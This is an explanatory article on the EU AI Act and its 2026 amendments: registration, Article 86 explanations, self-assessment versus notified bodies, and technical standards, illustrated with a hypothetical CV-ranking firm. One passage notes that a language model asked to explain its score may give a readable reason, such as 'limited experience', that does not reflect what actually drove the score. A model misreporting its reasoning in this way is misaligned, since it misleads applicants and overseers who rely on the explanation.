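- **Products under Annex I.** The duty to register covers only the uses in Annex III, so AI that controls lift doors has no entry.

Secrecy in policing can be defended, because a public description of how a system detects forged documents could help forgers, but the secure section also hides systems whose details would not help criminals. It covers areas in which people usually cannot refuse to deal with the authority, such as asylum, where applicants cannot take their application to another office that uses different software.

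### The dispute over exempt systems

The Commission first proposed to abolish the duty to register systems that are exempt under Article 6(3). Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November, called registration a "disproportionate compliance burden" for systems that pose no significant risk. Providers would still have had to document their assessment and show it to an authority on request. The industry group EAIF had asked for this change a month earlier in its *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025).

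The EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, advised against it. In a January press release, EDPB and EDPS (2026) said the change would significantly undermine accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption without good grounds in order to avoid public scrutiny. In February, 60 civil society organisations, independent public authorities and individuals sent lawmakers a joint letter opposing the deletion. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026), an article by a digital rights network that signed the letter, cites a Commission estimate that companies would save only about €100 each.

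The objectors had the better argument because the Commission relied on authorities asking for a provider's assessment, and an authority can hardly ask about a system it has never heard of. The proposal would also save little, although EDRi's figure covers only the cost of registering. Registration is meant to allow scrutiny of doubtful classifications, though a company may care more about avoiding that attention than about the cost.

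The Council and the European Parliament both sided with the objectors on the main point. *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that the Council restored a simplified duty to register in its position of 13 March 2026, and that two parliamentary committees did the same five days later. The final amendment keeps registration but removes from the entry the short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt and the list of member states where the system is available. *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, confirms that authorities can still request the full assessment.

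Suppose the ranking company registers its separate tool for reformatting CVs. The public will see the company's details, the tool's name, purpose and status, and which condition of the exemption the company relies on, but not its reasons. Readers will have to judge any claim that the tool performs a "narrow procedural task" from the stated purpose alone. The loss of the country list will also make supervision harder, because an authority in Portugal will not be able to tell from the entry whether anyone sells the tool there.

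Providers of exempt systems in policing and migration disclose even less. They register these systems in the secure section of the EU database, where Article 49 does not require them to state which condition for exemption they relied on. An authority that wants to know why such a system is exempt has to ask the provider.

### What job applicants are told

Article 13 gives applicants no rights. They cannot demand the instructions from the ranking company, and the company does not have to write the instructions so that applicants can understand them. Applicants' rights come from other articles, and most of those rights apply against the employer.

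Under Article 26, deployers who use a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. This duty starts on 2 December 2027. According to a recital, deployers should also explain the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. People need this notice because they have no reason to ask what the software did if they don't know it was used.

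#### Disclosure under Article 50

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers AI systems whether or not they are high-risk. The Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) two weeks earlier. The article has four main duties:

- Providers must make sure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious.
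- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
- Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

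None of this helps an applicant whose CV the software ranks in the background, because the applicant never interacts with the software. Article 50 would cover a chatbot that interviews candidates but would not require the ranking company to reveal how the chatbot scores their answers.

#### The right to an explanation under Article 86

A rejected applicant can use Article 86 to ask the employer for an explanation. The European Commission's online text of *Article 86* sets these conditions:

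- The deployer made the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The employer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. EU or national law can make exceptions. In a useful reply, the employer might tell the applicant that the software ranked them 212th out of 400, that recruiters read only the first 60 applications, and that the software scored them low mainly because it found no experience with children. The applicant could then point out that they had spent two years on a children's ward and that the software must have misread the CV.

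BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right to explanation, calls for this kind of explanation in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It says explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A letter with no explanation beyond "AI supported our selection process" would not meet that standard.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An employer that simply follows the ranking may therefore already owe applicants an explanation under the GDPR. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article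 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR right overshadows it. Article 86 still fills a gap in hiring, where the decision is often not solely automated because a recruiter weighs the ranking with other factors.

It is less clear when applicants can start to use Article 86, but for recruitment software the better reading is 2 December 2027. The article covers only high-risk systems and, as with conformity assessment, no system is high-risk until Article 6 applies, which for recruitment software is on that date. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), an Austrian government guide from before the amendment, gives 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not expressly postpone Article 86. An applicant could also argue for the earlier date because Annex III already lists recruitment software and an employer does not need technical standards to explain its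 own decision. This argument has some merit, because missing standards were a main reason for the delay. Even after the later date, the transitional rules may exclude many older systems from the right.

### Can anyone explain the score?

Critics of Article 13 object that the Act does not define "sufficiently transparent", so providers cannot know how much they must explain. The complaint is common in research on regulation and software. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues cite a review in which 255 studies reported difficulties with compliance, and 96 of those listed the abstractness of the rules as one.

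There is also a technical objection, which is that current methods may not reveal why a model produced a particular output. Suppose the software gives every applicant 50 points and adds 30 for nursing experience, which it can recognise from either a job title or a description of duties. An applicant whose CV contains both scores 80. One way to explain the score is to remove one item at a time:

| CV | Score |
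|---|---|
| Complete | 80 |
| Without the job title | 80 |
| Without the duties | 80 |
| Without either | 50 |

Removing either item alone doesn't change the score, so by this method neither appears to have mattered. Another common method, Shapley values, adds the items in every possible order and averages how much each one adds to the score. Here, whichever item comes first adds 30 points and the other adds none, so each gets an average of 15. The two methods give different explanations of the same score, and an applicant who saw only the first would be misled. Calculating Shapley values also takes much more computation as the number of items grows. A CV with 20 items has more than a million combinations, so in practice companies estimate the values from a sample.

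A company that uses a language model can also ask the model to explain its score. The explanation will be easy to read, but it is more output from the same model and may not describe what produced the score. If changing the name on a CV lowers the score while the stated reason remains "limited experience", that reason is incomplete or false.

Defenders of Article 13 can answer that it requires only enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, not a full account of the model's inner workings. The right amount depends on the system and its users. The ranking company could test whether its software is transparent enough by giving 30 recruiters its instructions and some sample rankings, then asking what a three-point difference means and when they should distrust a score. If most answer wrongly, the software is not transparent enough, however sophisticated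 its explanations are. The Commission is preparing guidelines on the high-risk requirements, which may clarify the standard.

This answer is convincing for employers, who can learn more from error rates and known limits than from a breakdown of each score. It is less convincing for applicants, who want to know why they were rejected. An employer can always describe its own procedure, such as reading only the first 60 applications. But it can explain the score only as well as the provider's software allows, and Article 13 requires information about explanatory features only "where applicable". A provider that sells a score without an explanation could leave its customers unable to give a good explanation under Article 86. The ranking company should therefore test its explanations before release, for instance by altering the item that the software marks as decisive and checking whether the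 score changes.

### The documents that stay confidential

The public can read the instructions but not the technical documentation, which contains the test reports, the risk assessment and the reasons for the provider's choice of metrics. The provider does not have to publish it, and Article 78 requires authorities and notified bodies that obtain it to protect trade secrets, including source code. Critics argue that this keeps the best evidence from the people with the strongest reason to examine it, such as rejected applicants, trade unions and independent researchers.

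Outside research on high-risk AI systems can be hard. Systems on the market are often proprietary, so Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues searched for open-source programs. Of the 128 projects they found, only ten met their criteria, which included adequate documentation and a named organisation that used the system. They chose three but dropped one, a system for scoring the risk of welfare fraud, because journalists, not the provider, had written its documentation.

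Providers have good reasons to keep some of the file private. Applicants who knew exactly how the software scored CVs could tailor theirs to it, and a list of successful attacks on the software would help anyone who wanted to cheat. A company that had to publish every test might also run fewer tests or describe the results less frankly.

Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies that protect applicants, obtain the documentation they need for their work, even when it is confidential. Under the 2026 amendment, they request it through the market surveillance authority, which must get missing documents from the provider or deployer where necessary and reply without undue delay. They can still ask companies directly where other laws give them that power. EDRi had urged lawmakers to preserve these bodies' powers and independence, and under the new route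 they do depend on how quickly another authority acts.

Trade secrets do not automatically justify refusing an individual's request either. In 2025 the Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If the company claims that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much she can see. Courts may well take a similar approach to the AI Act's Article 86.

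These answers justify keeping source code and details of attacks secret, but not summary test results. Applicants cannot manipulate the software by learning that it finds 73% of suitable people who trained abroad and 83% of other suitable people. Yet the provider has to publish such figures only if it considers them "appropriate" for the instructions, and an equality body will see the full results only if it has a reason to ask for them.

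## Self-assessment and outside assessment

The technical documentation stays confidential. If the system is software that ranks job applicants, nobody outside the company has to read the documentation before release. The provider reviews it, decides whether the software meets the requirements and signs a declaration that it does. Providers of some other high-risk systems must first convince a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated, that their systems meet the requirements.

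Article 43 assigns each system to a route, mainly according to why the system is high-risk:

| High-risk system | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as ranking job applicants | The provider |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications and chooses to do the assessment itself |
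| AI in products under Section A of Annex I | Whoever assesses the product under its own law: a notified body for lifts, sometimes the manufacturer for toys |

### What internal control involves

The Act's name for self-assessment is "internal control". Annex VI, which the 2026 amendment left unchanged, reduces it to three checks by the provider:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
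2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.
3. It verifies that its design and development process, and its monitoring of the system after release, match the documentation.

The third check is the most likely to reveal a problem. The ranking company may state in its file that it set its 1% limit for the effect of applicants' names before testing, while the version history shows that an engineer raised the limit a day after the first results. Or the test reports may describe an older language model than the one customers will use.

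A provider's file may also omit some of the product's functions. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that a provider of AI agents should start with a complete list of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The recruitment agent in their example ranks candidates, but also schedules interviews and drafts rejection emails. If the ranking company added those two functions after writing its file, comparing the file with the product should reveal the omission.

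Annex VI gives the company wide discretion in assessing its own system. It does not require new tests, so the company can rely on the reports already in the file. The checkers need not be independent of the developers, and the engineer who wrote the file may approve it. The company receives no certificate and does not have to send its conclusions to anyone. It would be wise to assign the assessment to staff who did not build the software and earn no commission on it, have them repeat some of the tests, and keep a signed record, since an authority may ask years later how the company reached its conclusion.

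Internal control also doesn't cover all of a provider's duties. Article 16 requires compliance with EU accessibility law, so a recruiter who uses a screen reader may have a legitimate complaint about software that passed all three checks.

#### The quality management system

Article 17 lists thirteen aspects that a quality management system must cover. Besides procedures for design, testing and data, the provider needs a strategy for complying with the Act, a way to report serious incidents and a plan for dealing with authorities and customers. It also has to manage its resources, including security of supply, which matters if its product would stop working when another firm withdrew a language model.

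Every provider may scale its quality management system to the size of its organisation, as long as it keeps the rigour needed to comply. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council allowed small and medium-sized companies to meet some elements of the system in a simplified way. The 2024 text had allowed this only for microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff. The Commission must issue guidelines specifying which elements can be simplified.

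Firms with "partner" or "linked" enterprises cannot use the simplified option. If another company owns 30% of the ranking company, for example, the two would normally be partners, because the usual threshold is 25%. A startup with a large corporate investor should check whether it qualifies before relying on the simplified option.

### When a biometric system needs an outside assessor

Annex III covers three kinds of biometric system: remote identification of people, categorisation by sensitive or protected characteristics, and emotion recognition. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 43*, the provider of such a system may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications. A notified body is compulsory in these situations:

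- No harmonised standards exist, and no common specifications are available.
- Standards exist, but the provider has applied only part of them or none.
- Common specifications exist in place of missing standards, but the provider has not applied them.
- The EU has published a standard with a restriction. The outside assessment then covers only the restricted part.

According to European Parliament Research, only the quality management standard had appeared as of October 2026. If the duties began today, every provider of a high-risk biometric system would therefore need a notified body to assess the system. Providers may be able to choose between self-assessment and a notified body if the other standards appear in time.

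This test has little to do with how dangerous a system is. A provider of face recognition for football stadiums could assess its own system if it followed the standards, while a provider that used its own, stricter methods could not. The legislator presumably assumed that a provider has less room for self-serving judgements when someone else wrote the standards. How far that holds depends on how much the standards leave to the provider.

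A provider that needs a notified body can normally choose any of them. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, however, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. In many countries this will be the data protection authority, and for EU institutions it is the European Data Protection Supervisor. The arrangement keeps sensitive police systems away from private assessors, but it also means that an authority later supervises a system it approved, and may have to admit that its own assessment missed a serious fault.

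### How a notified body assesses a system

Suppose a company sells software that estimates shoppers' moods from a store's cameras. The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and education, so the software is legal as long as it doesn't analyse the staff, but it is high-risk. The European Commission's online text of *Annex VII* sets out the procedure that the company would go through:

1. **Application.** The company applies for an assessment of both its quality management system and the software's technical documentation. It must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, so it cannot ask several and wait for the friendliest answer.
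2. **Quality management.** The notified body checks the company's system against Article 17 and gives a reasoned decision.
3. **Documentation and data.** The notified body examines the file. Where relevant and necessary for its work, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate through a remote connection. It might discover that nearly all the faces belong to people under 50.
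4. **Extra tests.** The notified body may demand more evidence or more tests. If the company's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate ones itself, as appropriate.
5. **Access to the model.** The notified body may examine the trained model, including its parameters, but only if this is necessary and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It must give reasons for the request, and the law on trade secrets continues to apply.
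6. **Decision.** The notified body issues a certificate or refuses one, with detailed reasons. If the problem lies in the training data, the company has to retrain the system before it applies again.
7. **Audits.** After release, the notified body carries out periodic audits. It can visit the places where the company designs and tests its software, and run further tests.

Under Article 44, a certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, and one for an Annex I product at most five. The notified body can extend either certificate after a new assessment. The provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether they require a new assessment.

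Assessment by a notified body improves on internal control mainly because someone who did not build the system reads the technical documentation and can examine the data behind it. But the notified body is required to run its own tests only if it is dissatisfied with the company's, so a lenient assessor could approve the mood software based largely on the documentation.

The restriction on model access protects the company's most valuable secret and often hinders the assessor little. An assessor can learn whether the software misreads older faces by using a good set of photographs and checking the software's answers, without seeing its parameters. Access matters more for faults that appear only under rare conditions, which an assessor could miss even with thousands of test images. To get access in such cases, the assessor has to explain why ordinary tests are insufficient before it knows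 what the model contains.

### AI in products: when the manufacturer can still self-assess

Some product laws, such as the one on toys, let manufacturers that follow harmonised standards assess their own products. The AI Act leaves this option in place, so AI in a regulated product does not always need an outside assessor.

Under the amended Article 43(3), the manufacturer uses the assessment procedure in its own product law, and the AI requirements become part of that procedure. If the product law allows self-assessment for manufacturers that apply harmonised standards, the manufacturer may self-assess only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act.

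A toymaker that puts high-risk AI in a doll can do its own assessment of the doll once the toy and AI standards both exist, provided it follows them. Until the AI standards exist, it will need a notified body. A lift manufacturer needs a notified body even if it follows the standards, because lift law does not allow self-assessment.

The extra condition probably binds the toymaker, even though the same paragraph provides that a high-risk classification "does not affect the choice" of procedure and that manufacturers need not choose an outside assessment only because a product contains high-risk AI. The toymaker could object that the AI does affect its choice if missing AI standards force it to hire a notified body. But the legislator kept the specific condition when it rewrote the paragraph, which would make no sense if the condition never applied.

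Some products also have a use listed in Annex III. For example, software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is on that list and can also be a medical device. When it is both, the amended text has its provider follow the medical device procedure, which will usually involve assessment by a notified body. If the software were only on the Annex III list, the provider would assess it without a notified body.

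The European Parliament and Council also widened the assessment of products, which must now cover the quality management system and follow the rules on audits. These rules are written for assessments involving a notified body, and the amendment doesn't explain how they work for a toymaker that lawfully assesses itself. Presumably the toymaker checks its own system, as the ranking company does. The Commission's online text may be unreliable here, because it still displayed the old version of this paragraph after the amendment.

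Staff of Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessors, doubt that the product procedures suit AI (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, maps which procedure applies to which kind of system, based on the text before the amendment. They argue that because the Act relies on older product laws, its risk classification does not properly consider the risks specific to AI. For example, a simple medical device that its maker may certify alone is not high-risk under Article 6(1), however unpredictably its AI behaves.

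They also question whether several of the procedures can assess AI at all. Some older procedures check for differences between individual products, for instance by testing samples from a production line. This can reveal a badly made batch of door locks, but every copy of a program is the same, and its faults come from the design and the data.

Medical AI may also face less outside assessment. The European Parliament's health committee voted on a reform of the medical device laws on 3 December 2026. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that day that the reform would reduce independent checks and create exemptions from the AI Act. Its members earn money from such checks, so its warning deserves some caution.

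### When the AI Office is responsible

Under the new Article 75(1e), the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the outside assessment of certain systems. The Commission must entrust each assessment to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. It can take the task away from a body that performs it badly. The provider pays the notified body directly.

Working out which systems this covers takes two steps, because a system must be under the AI Office's exclusive supervision and must also need a third-party assessment. The AI Office supervises two groups:

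- **Systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model inside them.** The exceptions are AI related to Annex I products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.
- **Systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.** The EU designates these under the Digital Services Act, and they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

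In the first group, only biometric systems can need an outside assessment, because the exceptions exclude all Annex I products and providers assess every other Annex III use themselves. The mood software for shops would be an example if its developer had built it on a general-purpose model of its own and could not, or did not, use internal control.

The second group has no exception for products, so besides biometric systems it could include a medical device built into a search engine, such as a tool that examines photographs of moles. Such cases will probably be rare.

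The ranking software is in neither group. If the firm that supplies its language model launched a rival ranking tool, the AI Office would supervise that tool, but the firm would still assess it without an outside assessor.

Two assessment rules overlap when, for example, a company builds face recognition on its own general-purpose model and sells it to the police. Article 43 requires a national authority to act as the notified body, while Article 75(1e) assigns the assessment to the AI Office. The exception for the police covers only systems that they provide themselves, so it does not apply to a system they buy. The amendment has no provision on which rule prevails.

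### The declaration, the CE mark and emergencies

After the assessment, the provider draws up the EU declaration of conformity required by Article 47. Under Annex V, the declaration must identify the system and the provider, state that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility, and name any harmonised standards the provider used. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the system complies with EU data protection law. The declaration must be signed and include the signatory's name.

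The data protection statement is easy to overlook. Internal control under Annex VI does not cover compliance with the GDPR as a whole, so whoever signs for the ranking company needs separate advice on GDPR compliance. The company must also keep the declaration up to date and translate it into a language that authorities can easily understand in each country where it sells the software.

The provider then adds the CE mark, followed under Article 48 by a notified body's identification number if the procedure involved one. The mood software would therefore carry a number, unlike the ranking software. An employer who knows what the number means can tell whether an outside assessor was involved. Many buyers will probably take a mark without a number as a sign of official approval, although it records only the company's own claim that the system complies.

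Article 46 allows release before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, environmental protection or the protection of key industrial assets and infrastructure. For example, an ambulance service might need software to sort emergency calls during an epidemic. The market surveillance authority can authorise the software for a limited period while the provider finishes the assessment, but only if the authority itself concludes that the software meets the requirements. Other member states and the Commission then have 15 days to object.

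In an urgent case, such as an imminent threat to life, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without authorisation if they request it during or shortly after use. If authorisation is refused, they must stop using the system at once and discard all the results. For products under Section A of Annex I, only the exceptions in the product laws apply.

A shortage of assessors is not one of the exceptional reasons, so a provider that cannot find a notified body in time has to wait.

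### How many notified bodies are there?

To become a notified body, a testing company applies to an authority in its own country. The authority checks the company's staff, competence and independence under Article 31, then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which can object. A notified body must be independent of the providers it assesses, and may not offer them consultancy that would compromise its judgement.

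Each designation covers only certain kinds of system. Annex XIV, added in 2026, contains 22 codes: 11 for product laws, three for biometric systems and eight for types of technology, including generative AI and AI agents. To assess the mood software, a body would need the code for emotion recognition and probably the one for machine learning on images and video. There is no code for recruitment, credit scoring or education, because providers assess those systems themselves. The ranking company could pay a testing firm for a voluntary review, but the result would have no status under Article 43.

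Article 35 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies (text in DATUREX's *Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies*). Readers can check the list for the current number of bodies, which changes whenever a member state designates one or withdraws a designation.

Capacity for outside assessment is probably limited, because many countries were slow to set up the authorities that designate assessors. Germany has a large testing industry, but its upper house cleared the law implementing the Act only in July 2026, eleven months after the rules on notified bodies began to apply. The TÜV-Verband welcomed the law and called for an efficient designation process to be set up quickly, in a press release on the business news site Mittelstand Cafe (*KI-MIG*, 2026).

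The amendment requires only one application under the AI Act from a body that already assesses several kinds of product. The body can combine this with its application under the product law if that law provides for it. The amendment also allows existing notified bodies for products to assess high-risk AI before they are designated under the AI Act, if an authority has already checked their independence and competence.

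The duration of this interim power is less clear. Article 43(3) requires these bodies to apply for designation by 28 January 2028 but sets no end date. Recital 18 describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, it would expire before the duties for products begin, and a body still waiting for designation in August 2028 could not carry out assessments. A recital cannot override an article, so a body that applied on time has a good argument that it may continue. Manufacturers will want the Commission to confirm this before they book an assessment.

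### A trial of self-certification

There is little evidence yet on how self-assessment works in practice. One of the few detailed attempts comes from Graz in Austria, where Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, assessed software that recognises emotions in faces. The software came from an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression.

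The researchers used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue covers six dimensions of trustworthy AI, and they assessed two of them, reliability and fairness. They rebuilt the original software because its developers no longer maintained it. They then looked for weaknesses, made improvements and went through the questions again.

The rebuilt software sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. It was right 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the accuracy figures in the documentation did not show this. Fairness could not be checked because the data contained no information on age, sex or ethnicity.

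After adding data, labelling the faces by group and enlarging the model, the researchers obtained these results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 79% |
| Accuracy for women and men | not measured | 70% and 66% |
| Accuracy for White, Asian and Black people | not measured | 70%, 67% and 62% |
| Accuracy for people over 70 | not measured | 46% |

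Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved software met the catalogue's criteria for both dimensions. They found the process useful during development because answering the questions revealed faults and produced documentation. This supports the case for serious self-assessment, but it also exposes a weakness in Annex VI, since a provider that only read its file, as the second check requires, could have missed the low confidence.

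The software is overconfident, at 79% confidence and 68% accuracy, but the researchers counted its higher confidence as an improvement. The two accuracy figures are not directly comparable because the improved model was tested on a different mix of images. Another program supplied the group labels, so its mistakes affect the fairness figures.

The researchers also decided which results were good enough. They called a gap of almost eight percentage points between ethnic groups acceptable without explaining why. They left the poor result for people over 70 uncorrected because they could not find more training data and older people were not the installation's main audience. Both decisions may be defensible for an art project, but they show how much discretion assessors have when they set their own limits, even if they have no product to sell.

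The trial could not establish that the software complies with the AI Act, as the researchers stress. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and the project did not include a full quality management system, the other four dimensions or a declaration of conformity. In addition, emotion recognition is a biometric use, so its provider cannot choose self-assessment without harmonised standards or common specifications. The trial also could not show whether an independent assessor would have agreed, because none took part.

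### Should companies assess themselves?

The main objection to internal control is the conflict of interest. The ranking company loses sales if its own software fails the assessment. It also chose the metrics, thresholds and test data, so a manager who wants the software to pass has several ways to get that result without lying. Job applicants bear most of the risk but have no part in deciding whether the software passes.

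It is also hard to justify separate assessment rules for biometrics by the harm these systems can do. Shop software that misreads a customer's mood might show them an irrelevant advertisement. Ranking software can deprive people of jobs, and other systems in Annex III affect university places, credit and asylum. The shop software may need an outside assessor, but the others don't unless product law requires one.

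Defenders of self-assessment can reply that outside assessors have a conflict of interest too. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with providers. A notified body known for strictness may lose customers to a more lenient one, and outside assessors have missed serious faults in other industries. These problems are a better argument for improving the rules on who picks the assessor than for having no assessor, since a body that depends on many customers has less at stake in one product than its maker does. Under Article 75(1e), the provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body, so the provider loses much of its power to choose its assessor.

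Capacity is a more serious problem. The appliedAI Institute for Europe identified 142 German startups with at least one high-risk product or service. If each needed one outside assessment taking 40 working days, the total would be 5,680 working days, or about a year of full-time work for 28 people. Established companies and the other 26 member states would add to that. If every provider needed a certificate by 2 December 2027, many would have to stop selling while they waited, including those with good products.

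Outside assessment can also be expensive. A fee that a large recruitment platform would hardly notice could use up a small company's testing budget, and software that changes often may need several assessments. Some of the money would pay for the assessor to learn what the company's engineers already know. The engineers remember which tests failed during development and which applicants the data barely cover, and an assessor who sees only the finished file may never think to ask. But a company that knows about a fault can also hide it, which is partly why Annex VII includes powers to inspect data and demand new tests.

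A company that gets its self-assessment wrong can be fined under Article 99 for breaching its duties as a provider. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The threat of a fine deters companies only if an authority looks at the file, and a company may reasonably guess that none will.

On balance, the limited capacity of testing companies is a good reason to start with self-assessment in 2027, but not to keep it permanently. Testing companies will train staff to assess recruitment software only if someone needs them to, and there is currently no code for it. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend the notified-body procedure, "or parts thereof", to the other uses in Annex III, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm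 and whether enough notified bodies are available.

The option of using only part of the procedure deserves more attention than it gets. For ranking software, a notified body could run a fixed set of tests using its own CVs, compare the results for different groups of applicants, and leave the quality management system to the company. This would cost much less than a full assessment and would cover the area where the company's interests differ most from those of applicants. To decide whether this is necessary, the Commission will need evidence of how well companies assess themselves. Companies do not send their assessments to anyone, so most of that evidence will have to come from market surveillance authorities that request the files.

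## Technical standards as the measure of compliance

The Act's requirements are too vague for an authority to measure a provider's file against, because they use words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" instead of figures and test methods. EU product law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which private standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. For instance, the toy law bans small parts that a toddler could choke on, and a standard describes the test cylinder that a loose part must not fit inside. The EU has divided the work between laws and standards in this way since 1985.

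A good standard for applicant-ranking software could specify how many CVs to test, which groups to compare and how to report the results. But the AI standards are years late, and by October 2026 only one of them had legal effect.

### What a provider gains by following a standard

Under Article 40, if a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard, authorities must assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Until then, a company gains no legal advantage by following the standard.

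Following a standard helps the ranking company mainly by shifting the burden of proof. The company shows that it followed the standard, and an authority that still finds the software inadequate has to explain why. Without a standard, the company has to persuade the authority that its own metrics and sample sizes were appropriate. Standards are voluntary, so the company may use its own methods if it describes them in the technical documentation.

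The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. Suppose a future standard requires the company to measure detection rates for men and women but sets no limit on the difference. If the company finds rates of 92% and 68%, the presumption covers its method of measurement but not its decision to sell the software anyway. The company must still carry out the conformity assessment and comply with other laws, such as the GDPR and equality law. Under Article 79, an authority can conclude that the standard is deficient. Article 82 also lets an authority order action against a system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

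According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, each referenced standard will have an annex that matches its clauses to provisions of the AI Act. Providers should read this annex first, because it shows where they still have to prove compliance by other means.

### The standards under way

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, private associations whose members are the national standards bodies, for standards on ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021.

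Experts in JTC 21 write a draft. National standards bodies then vote on it during a consultation called an "enquiry", in which anyone can comment. A second, formal vote normally follows. After the standard is published, the Commission assesses it and decides whether to reference it.

In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that a standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests must be reproducible, and it should not interpret the law. About a dozen officials applied these criteria to all the drafts in February 2025. They found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the drafts fitted together.

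The titles in the table come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, and the stages, given for 10 July, come from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Main article | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Approved and about to appear |
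| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Consultation until 20 August |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Under development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Under development |
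| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | 15 | Consultation finished, new vote to follow |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | Under development |

In October, European Parliament Research still described every standard except the first as under development.

The ranking company cannot use the computer vision standard, because its software processes text. An international committee is working on a counterpart for language, ISO/IEC 23282, which JTC 21 could consider adopting. The drafts on bias and datasets, which matter most to the company, are among the least advanced.

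The first standard took just under a year to go from the start of consultation, on 30 October 2025, to a reference in the Official Journal, on 14 October 2026. This is a rough guide to how long the others may take. If the bias standard went to consultation in September 2026 and took as long, its reference would appear between mid-August and mid-September 2027. The company would then have about three months to apply the standard before its duties begin. If the Commission found defects, fixing them would delay the reference.

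### The first standard with legal effect

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286, the quality management standard, on 30 July 2026. European Parliament Research gives October 2026, but that is the date when the Official Journal published the reference to the standard. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the standard took effect on 14 October, when the Journal published Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274. EN 18286 therefore provides a presumption of conformity, although the quality management duty it supports does not yet bind providers of high-risk systems.

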